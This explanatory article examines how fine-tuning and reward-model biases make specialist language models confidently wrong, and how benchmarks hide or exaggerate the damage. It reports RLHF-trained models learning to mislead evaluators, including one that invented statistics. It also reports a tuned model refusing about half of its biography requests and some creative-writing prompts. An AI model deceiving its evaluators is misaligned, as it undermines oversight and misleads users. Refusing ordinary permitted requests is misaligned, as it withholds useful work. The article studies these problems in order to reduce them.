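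Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model writes the two metformin answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the tuned model writes the wrong one $e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$ times as often as the right one. A 55% preference for the wrong answer thus becomes an 88% chance that the model writes it rather than the right one. These numbers are invented, and if the reward model deducted 0.6 for the error instead of 0.3, the correct answer would score higher.

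### Errors that raters miss

Raters may deduct little for an error because they often overlook errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers look for ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Other workers rated the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

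Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make five models write more or less assertively, and in more or less complex language. They checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Overall, the crowd workers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), though this doesn't show which caused which.

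Complex language did not hide errors in the same way. It correlated with rated quality at 0.53, but crowd workers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in others, and the researchers found that complex answers contained fewer. The study is therefore better evidence against a confident tone than against technical vocabulary. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis also estimated the true error rates.

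In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training a model on rewards with the same weaknesses as human judges. They trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. For the reading questions, the model chose between two options and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of such arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, which imitated how people check code.

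Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes for each program. The table shows how much more often they approved the models' answers after training, and how often they approved wrong ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
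| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent at least as long on the tuned models' answers as on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

The models trained on reading questions learned to invent more convincing evidence and to contradict themselves less. In one case, a model persuaded an evaluator that a wrong answer was right by making up statistics. The content of the arguments changed along with their tone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of expert style. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more errors.

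### How lay readers and specialists judge expert-sounding answers

The best evidence on jargon comes from psychology. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people for *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but more satisfying, because people assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in them. People were less impressed by poor explanations with jargon when they tried to write their own.

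People can also trust an answer too much because it is easy to read. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed lay participants medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Four physicians had already checked the model's answers. Participants rated the model's less accurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and found them easier to understand. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, longer explanations also made users more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

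Readers don't always trust a confident tone more. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read one hedged and one assertive text about artificial sweeteners, and gave the hedged one a higher trust score (3.56 versus 3.19). After language models had repeatedly passed the texts to one another, the scores rose to 4.30 for the hedged text and 4.36 for the assertive one. Readers also disagree about technical language. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), which compared research abstracts, some readers thought that the technical vocabulary in model-written abstracts hid a lack of substance.

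Specialists are more sceptical in some studies. *Generics in science communication* (2026) tested statements that present a finding as generally true. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them less credible than laypeople did, while other scientists' ratings did not differ from laypeople's. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them more credible than laypeople did. The specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) mostly preferred that a model admit its limits rather than attempt an unreliable answer.

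Raters with specialist knowledge can still disagree about the facts. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert compared answers from physicians and a chatbot to 70 questions about drug treatment. The beginner found factual errors in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%, and they often disagreed about which answers contained errors. But all three preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time, so the chatbot's style did not sway them.

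Therapists were more favourable to language models in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), where both they and general users rated the models' answers above those of licensed therapists. The models may simply have written better answers, since the ratings covered qualities such as clarity and encouragement, which are part of good support.

Developers could reduce these biases by hiring specialists and giving them time to check claims. But Wen and colleagues point out that the people who supply preference data are often anonymous and untrained, and may spend only about a minute on a comparison.

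### Reward models that prefer jargon

A reward model can give higher scores to answers with jargon even when people don't prefer them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same widely used preference dataset. They tested five features of style: length, lists, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

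For the jargon test, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to 100 real user questions in more technical language. In one example, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote each technical answer to remove the added jargon. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that side effects of rewriting would influence both versions. Three people picked the version they preferred in each pair, and the majority choice counted.

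The researchers measured how often a reward model disagreed with that majority:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\bigr|$$

Here $\Delta s_i$ is the jargon version's score minus the other version's score in pair $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0]$ is 1 if that difference is positive and 0 otherwise. $h_i$ is 1 if most people preferred the jargon version and 0 otherwise. Average disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than choosing at random, but only about 15% for lists. It averaged 39.4% across all five features.

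These pairs were meant to differ only in style, so they show an excessive preference for jargon but not a willingness to accept errors to get it. Also, the human judges were crowd workers, and a nephrologist might reasonably prefer "nephrotoxic" to "can harm the kidneys".

Some of the bias could come from a mild imbalance in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training examples. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one contained a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Jargon may not have caused raters to prefer the answers that contained it, since answers with more technical terms may also have been more detailed or accurate.

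The reward models exaggerated these tendencies. On the rewritten pairs, where little had changed except the five added features, people slightly disliked the features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their preferences), while the reward models clearly favored them (+0.36).

The Bradley–Terry formula helps to show how a small imbalance can grow. If jargon were the only difference between two answers, a reward model that fitted the 54.4% exactly would give jargon a bonus of

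$$\ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18$$

This bonus is small, but it would make the jargon version score higher in every such pair. The disagreement measure counts only which version scores higher, so it would record a 100% preference for jargon. Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from ignoring the size of the score difference. A small bonus can still affect a language model, because training pushes it towards higher-scoring answers. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the metformin example, a bonus of 0.18 would raise the share of jargon-laden answers from 50% to about 85%.

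### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them further on pairs in which the answer raters had rejected contained jargon. They took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected one, leaving the raters' preference unchanged. They did the same for the other features and mixed in some ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

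Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon, 22.8 for vagueness and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, where the correction went too far. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

The improvement for jargon is substantial, though the reward models' preferences still differed from people's on about a third of the pairs or more. The counterexamples teach the reward model only that jargon can appear in a worse answer, not how to recognise a false dose. Pairs with the same amount of jargon and one changed fact would target that weakness more directly.

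Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and deducted points for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed the harm. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct such biases, and none included enough evidence to rule out a similar shift.

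### A preference for confident answers

Reward models also tend to favour confident answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models answers that either stated a claim directly or began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should score the direct version higher when the claim is right and the hedged version higher when it is wrong. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They were also less likely to score a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged, which lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

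The preference for directness partly concealed what the reward models could tell about the answers. Fein and colleagues compared each reward model's internal representations of hedged and direct answers, and used the average difference to find a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that marks hedging. They then removed that direction from the representation $\mathbf{h}$ of each answer before the reward model scored it:

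$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. Their general accuracy did not fall significantly. This correction is more selective than a fixed bonus for caution, which could teach a language model to hedge everything.

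But a biased reward model doesn't always produce an overconfident language model. The experiment with Llama 3.2 3B used one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to favour wrong answers stated directly. Without the deduction for length, tuning didn't change the language model's expressed confidence or accuracy. The training was fairly short and covered only one small model, but the result shows that the bias can have little effect until something else in the reward changes.

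### Calibration after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning

Models that have been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning tend to be poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six such models with the pre-trained versions they came from. On MMLU questions, the tuned models were 3.7 points more accurate on average, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.131 higher. Presenting the questions in a chat format raised ECE by another 0.027. These results can't show which kind of training made calibration worse.

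There is a theoretical reason to suspect preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to match its probabilities to how often each answer occurs in the training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference tuning without a separate reward model, has no such target. Its loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

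This is the Bradley–Terry formula with changes in the model's own probabilities in place of scores. For any one pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however uncertain the facts are. Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in answer-only reinforcement learning in mathematics. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) finds that answer-only training produces more overconfidence than training with rewards that also take the model's confidence into account.

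Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the three methods in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained copies of Qwen3 4B on the same questions from seven benchmarks covering reading, common sense, news topics, mathematics and general knowledge. On multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured the probability the model gave to its chosen label. For written answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "Yes".

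| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Separation of right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Supervised fine-tuning produced by far the best calibration. On one set of common-sense questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning had almost 100% confidence in a group of answers, but only 54% of them were right. In the corresponding group for supervised fine-tuning, confidence and accuracy were both about 61%.

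In Xie and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning and DPO both lowered expected calibration error (ECE), partly because accuracy rose, and only DPO made the model's confidence worse at separating right from wrong answers. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that both methods degraded the model's confidence. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair poor calibration and that more reward-based training repairs much less of it. The DPO data also contained no human preferences. The rejected answers were random wrong labels or blank responses, so the comparison tests the training method and not the biases of raters.

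The result rules out the claim that supervised fine-tuning always harms calibration, but the training data were unusually favourable. They came from the same benchmarks as the test questions and included examples that taught the model to judge whether its own answers were right. For mathematics and general knowledge, the model learned from correct answers that it had written itself, so it rarely had to copy facts it didn't know. Training on its own solutions raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the benchmark's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

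A model can also be well calibrated in this sense and still confidently make things up. If it gives each of 20 possible doses of the fictional drug tervadine a probability of 5% and is right 5% of the time, its internal certainty is perfectly calibrated. But the reader sees only the answer, "Give 12 mg twice daily", and not the 5% probability behind it.

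## How tests can hide or exaggerate the loss

A model that confidently invents a dose can still do well on a medical exam. Exams, automatic fact-checkers and model judges all miss some errors and mark some correct answers as wrong. A specialist model can therefore look better or worse than its starting model because of the test alone.

### Multiple-choice exams and written answers

A multiple-choice question hides any error that isn't among its options. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model assigns a 60% probability to the correct eGFR cut-off for metformin, which is 30. After fine-tuning, it assigns 25% to 30 and 50% to 45, which is wrong, and spreads the rest thinly across other values. It will now usually give the wrong cut-off in a written answer. But if an exam's options are 15, 30, 60 and 90, the model will still pick 30, and its score won't change.

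*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested six fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice questions and on writing biographies. The versions differed mainly in how far their training answers kept to facts the model already knew. On the multiple-choice questions, which covered common misconceptions, all six scored between 52.2 and 55.5. In the biographies, the share of claims that an automatic checker found supported ranged from 34.0% to 56.2%. One version did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the multiple-choice test (52.6 against 54.4) but clearly better in the biographies (45.1% against 36.0%). The two tests cover different subjects, so format may explain only part of the contrast. Testing the same facts in both formats would give a cleaner comparison.

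Tests with written answers can instead exaggerate the loss, because the program that grades them may mark a right answer wrong. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared medical models with the models they were built from on exam-style questions. When the models answered freely, a program looked for the right option in the text and rejected answers that matched several options. The medical models did significantly worse in 34.8% of these comparisons. When the models could produce only an option letter, the figure fell by more than half, to 14.6%. Testers should still report how often a model fails to give a usable answer, but separately from how often it gets the facts wrong.

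### Unmatched models and tuned prompts

Developers often compare a specialist model with the wrong baseline. Jeong and colleagues reviewed how the developers of nine medical models had tested them. Six had compared their model with the one they started from, and none had checked whether the difference could be due to chance. In one case, developers had fine-tuned their model on an exam's training questions and compared it with a medical model that had only been given a prompt.

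A difference in the models' ages can distort a comparison as much as unequal preparation. On a public leaderboard of medical tests, the general model Llama 3 8B beat Meditron 70B, a medical model built from the older Llama 2.

Model size also matters, but not on every measure. In tests by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, large and small models differed in web-search support by a Cohen's d of 0.28, about twice the difference between general and scientific models (0.13). For support in survey papers, size made almost no difference (0.04) and specialisation made a larger one (0.15).

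Even a matched pair can mislead if the prompt suits only one of the models. Suppose two models are equally good, and each change of prompt shifts a model's score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the shifts follow a bell curve and are independent, the best of 110 prompts will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Testers who pick the best prompt for the medical model and use it for both will then see a false gain of about

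$$2.5 \times 2 = 5 \text{ points}$$

Jeong and colleagues avoided this by choosing a prompt for each model separately. They tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions. Then they resampled the test questions 10,000 times to see whether each difference could be chance. The table shows how the medical models did with three solved examples in the prompt:

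| Questions | Significantly better | No clear difference | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Patients' records | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The second row is based on only 30 comparisons. The losses fell to 36.0% when the prompts contained no solved examples and the tests included more kinds of record. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered fewer models and found almost the same pattern for medical knowledge.

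These results look very different from those of Ren and colleagues, whose medical models mostly improved on existing benchmarks. Different prompts may explain some of the disagreement, but the models also differed. Many of Jeong and colleagues' models had extra training on medical papers, while several of Ren and colleagues' had been trained on exam questions, so both findings could be correct for the models tested.

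### Checking an answer claim by claim

Exam scores can't measure the accuracy of a paragraph that makes 20 claims. For longer answers, researchers usually check each claim in three steps:

1. **Split.** A language model breaks the answer into short statements.
2. **Retrieve.** A search program looks for passages relevant to each statement.
3. **Verify.** Another model decides whether the passages support the statement.

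Abu Ahmad and colleagues measured factual support with OpenFActScore and VeriScore, which share the first step. In the second step, OpenFActScore takes only the five closest paragraphs from its source, and VeriScore limits its web search to the past year.

Each step can go wrong on specialist text. Splitting can remove a condition, turning "In patients with an eGFR below 30, metformin is contraindicated" into "Metformin is contraindicated", which is false for most patients. Some statements are too vague to check. One model generated the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings, with no comparison, and two annotators disagreed about whether the claim was scientifically checkable.

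Retrieval can return poor evidence or none. In the arts and humanities, VeriScore used Facebook more often than any other website. In the last step, a verifying model may fail to match "nephrotoxic" with "can harm the kidneys", which means the same thing.

The final score can hide errors as well. VeriScore combines the share of claims with support and the number of such claims:

$$\text{VeriScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P=\frac{s}{n}, \qquad R=\min\left(\frac{s}{19},1\right)$$

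Here $n$ is the number of claims, $s$ is the number of supported claims, and 19 is the median number of claims per answer in the study. An answer with 12 supported claims out of 15 scores 0.71, while one with 16 out of 24 scores 0.74. The second answer scores higher even though it has eight unsupported claims and the first has only three.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested how far people agreed with these measures. Two annotators in each field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it, judged 958 claims by two general models. They first decided whether a claim was worth checking, and agreed 77% of the time. For claims that were, they decided whether the evidence supported it. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who call most claims true will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

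$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the table, the chance figures follow from the other two columns.

| Who judged whether claims had support | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 72% | About 60% | 0.30 |
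| VeriScore and annotators | 69% | About 58% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore and annotators | 61% | About 59% | 0.05 |

OpenFActScore barely beat chance. VeriScore did almost as well as a second annotator, but the annotators relied mainly on web results that VeriScore had found, which probably raised its agreement with them. The annotators agreed with each other much more in the life sciences (a kappa of 0.57) than in the arts and humanities (0.06), so part of the problem is that people disagree about what counts as a supported claim. The two automatic measures also correlated at only 0.22 across 15,000 paragraphs, which means one score predicts only about 5% of the variation in the other.

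An unreliable checker can hide a loss or create one. Let $q$ be the true share of supported claims, $a$ the chance that the checker accepts a supported claim, and $b$ the chance that it accepts an unsupported one. The measured share is

$$m = aq + b(1-q)$$

If a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones from both models, a true drop of 10 points in accuracy appears as a drop of only 5. But suppose both models are right 80% of the time, and technical wording causes the checker to accept only 70% of the specialist model's correct answers. The specialist model then scores 62% and the other model 70%, even though they are equally accurate. Testers therefore need to compare the checker with human judgements separately for each model.

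The measure of valid references was more reliable. It agreed with a manual check of 115 references 90% of the time, which makes the fall in valid references the best-supported result from the seven scientific models. However, a real reference may still be irrelevant, and ten of the 35 references that existed had nothing to do with the concept in question.

### What refusals do to the score

Becker and colleagues asked their models for biographies of 500 people. The model trained with their most effective method refused 252 of the requests. In the biographies it did write, 56.2% of the claims had support, yet its overall score was 76.4%, because the scoring method treats a refusal as fully supported. If $x$ is the average support in the 248 biographies it wrote, then

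$$\frac{252 \times 1 + 248x}{500} = 0.764, \qquad x \approx 0.524$$

The average of 52.4% is a little below 56.2% because it gives every biography equal weight, while the higher figure gives every claim equal weight. The model with ordinary fine-tuning refused only four requests and scored 34.1%. Which model looks better depends on what a refusal is worth:

| Value of a refusal | Ordinary fine-tuning | New method |
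|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 34.1% | 76.4% |
| Left out | 33.6% | 52.4% |
| Zero | 33.3% | 26.0% |

The counts of claims are more informative than any of these averages. The new method cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but it also cut supported ones from 5,061 to 2,561. That might be a good tradeoff for medical advice, but readers can't tell from a score of 76.4% that the method removed about half of the supported claims.

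Refusals can exaggerate a loss too. The same method lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by 3.2 points. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing. On the remaining prompts, it did as well as the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why accuracy favours guessing

Most benchmarks do the opposite and give no credit for a refusal. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose such a benchmark asked 100 questions like the one about the fictional drug tervadine, with its 20 equally likely doses. A model that guessed every time would score about 5 points and give about 95 wrong doses, while a model that always said "I don't know" would score zero.

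A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)L, \quad\text{which is positive only if}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. A model that guessed a dose of tervadine would then lose an average of 2.8 points per question.

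The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking of real models. Kalai and colleagues give the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns show points per 100 questions with different penalties:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
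| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores 2 points higher, despite making almost three times as many errors. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per error would put it behind.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since a wrong dose matters more than a wrong film title. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. The researchers tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce errors, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, this check lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. The researchers then told the models that abstaining would earn half a point, which creates the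 same incentive as a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Under this rule, the check improved all four scores, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

A hedge is only a weak sign that a model's answer is wrong, so testers can't treat every hedged answer as an admission of ignorance. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, but 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. A test is easier to score if it asks models to abstain when unsure or to give a numerical confidence.

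### Model judges and confident wording

Using another language model to grade answers is cheap, but the judge may reward an answer's tone. *Style over Substance?*, published in October 2026, tested this with 504 conference papers. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and a cautious one, with instructions to keep the scientific content. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 1.5 in the originals. Six models then reviewed each version separately. The table shows the share of papers for which each version scored higher, and the share for which only one version would have been accepted.

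| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

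All six models favoured the confident versions. Gemma and Qwen rarely changed a decision, but only because they accepted nearly everything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most lopsided preference for confidence, even though its scores matched human reviewers' scores most closely.

The judges seem to have lowered scores for heavy hedging more than they raised them for bold claims. All six scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher. Some of the penalty may be reasonable, because nine times as many hedges can weaken a claim as well as its tone. An automatic check of factual consistency also rated the cautious versions as less faithful to the originals.

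Polished writing had much less effect than confidence. The researchers made another pair of versions, one with the richer vocabulary and more varied sentences typical of native English writers. None of the six judges significantly preferred the more polished version. The current evidence therefore suggests a bias towards confidence rather than good prose in general.

A judge that favors confident answers would overrate a specialist model that had learned an assured tone and underrate one that had learned to express doubt. Before using a judge to compare models, testers can measure this bias by having it score confident and cautious versions of the same answers.

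### A minimum test for a specialist model

A test for lost accuracy must compare the specialist model with the exact version it was fine-tuned from. To find out whether expert style caused the loss, developers also need a third model, fine-tuned for just as long on plain versions of the same answers.

All the models should get the same questions, length limit, sampling settings and access to search. Testers should try the same number of prompts for each model and choose among those prompts using questions that aren't in the final test. Each fact should appear once as a multiple-choice question and once as a request for a written answer. Some questions should have no answer, such as one asking for the dose of a drug that doesn't exist, and the instructions should state the penalty for an error.

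Specialists who don't know which model wrote which answer should grade a random sample of the written answers. They should read each claim in its original sentence and mark it right, wrong or too vague to check. If an automatic checker or model judge grades the rest, testers should report how well it agrees with the specialists on each model's answers.

A confidence score for every answer allows testers to measure calibration too. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend saying where the score comes from. Besides expected calibration error, testers should report the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

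$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose one model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Another gives half its answers 90% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and gives the other half 30% confidence and gets 30% of them right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the second has the better Brier score (0.15 against 0.24) because its confidence is lower on the answers that are more likely to be wrong, which helps users spot errors.

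For each model, the published results should include:

- the shares of right, wrong, withheld and unusable answers in each format;
- the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims per written answer, and the share of references that exist and are relevant;
- scores with penalties of 0, 1 and 3 points for an error;
- the calibration error and the Brier score.

Testers should also give a 95% confidence interval for each difference between the models, found by resampling the questions. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the specialist model is safe. If the interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 6, the test was too small to rule out a loss that could matter to patients.

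## How to keep training answers within what the model knows

Unknown facts in training answers can teach a model to guess. Developers who want a model to write like a specialist can therefore take those facts out and keep the vocabulary, tone and structure. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with the same data, starting model and tests. They call a training example knowledge-aligned if the starting model already knows every claim that the answer requires:

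$$\mathcal{C}(R^* \mid P) \subseteq \mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}})$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $R^*$ is the training answer, and $\mathcal{C}(R^* \mid P)$ is the set of claims the model must supply because the prompt doesn't contain them. $\mathcal{K}(M_{\text{base}})$ is everything the starting model knows. Nobody can list that directly, so each method must estimate it in its own way.

### Answers from the model itself

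The simplest method is to have the model write its own training answers before it is fine-tuned. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 2 70B for prompts that call for facts, and kept human answers for the rest, such as requests for stories. After fine-tuning on this mixture, 49.5% of the facts in the model's biographies were correct, compared with 44.7% after fine-tuning on human answers alone. Each biography had about seven fewer false facts and one fewer correct one, and the model followed instructions about as well. Before fine-tuning, the model had scored 53.1% when shown a few example biographies, so the mixture recovered only part of the loss.

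A smaller experiment showed that more accurate training answers can produce a less accurate model. Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents. The model got 55.4% of facts correct with the documents and 39.1% without them. Yet after fine-tuning on the document-based biographies, it scored 35.7%, compared with 37.9% after fine-tuning on the unaided ones. That gap is small for a test using biographies of 183 people. But preference tuning that favoured the document-based biographies over the unaided ones lowered the score to 23.5%, a drop that is much harder to attribute to chance.

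FLAME did not help in Becker and colleagues' comparison, which used the much smaller Qwen3 4B. They tested the model on WildHalu, a set of 500 prompts about real people, places, products and other subjects, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. An automatic checker found support for 73.0% of the model's claims after FLAME, compared with 76.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. FLAME trains on the model's own answers, which probably contain more errors when the model is small. Becker and colleagues therefore tried a version, Evidence Rewrite, that checks those answers against Wikipedia and rewrites them using only the supported claims. That raised the figure to 80.1%.

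### Cutting the claims a model finds unlikely

Another approach starts from the specialist's answer and cuts only the doubtful parts. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, call their version UNITcut. For each token $x$ of a claim, they add up the probabilities the starting model gives to alternatives that keep the meaning ($P_{\text{same}}$) and to those that contradict it ($P_{\text{contra}}$). The uncertainty of the whole claim is

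$$u = 1 - \prod_{x}\frac{P_{\text{same}}(x)}{P_{\text{same}}(x)+P_{\text{contra}}(x)}$$

Suppose a training answer gives 30 as the eGFR cut-off for metformin. Where "30" appears, the model assigns a probability of 50% to "30", 30% to other numbers and 20% to words that would start a different kind of statement. The formula excludes the last group, so the ratio is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. If the ratio for every other word is 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

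Wu and colleagues cut the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset and had a language model join the rest together. That share is arbitrary. If a model knew only half the facts in a specialist dataset, cutting a quarter would leave in many that it didn't know.

They tested the method on human-written answers from seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of correct claims from 50.2% to 70.5% in biographies and from 73.8% to 88.9% on WildHalu. The answers also became less informative. GPT-4o was prompted to compare them with a reference model's answers, ignoring whether they were true, and Llama's score on WildHalu fell from 18.8 to 10.5 (50 would mean a tie). Qwen2.5 14B gained only 4.9 and 2.5 points in accuracy, perhaps because it had already learned more of the facts. None of these tests focused on biomedicine or finance, so they don't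 show how much the method would help in those fields.

Wu and colleagues also propose keeping the full answer and adding a list of the claims the model is unsure about. Readers then know what to check, but the model still learns to write the uncertain claims.

### Asking the model what it knows

A model may give a claim a low probability because of its wording, even if it knows the fact. Becker and colleagues' main method, Recall Rewrite, therefore asks the starting model questions about each claim:

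1. GPT-5 mini splits the training answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. It writes five questions about each remaining claim.
3. The starting model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini labels each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions received a supporting answer and no more than two received a contradicting one.
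6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

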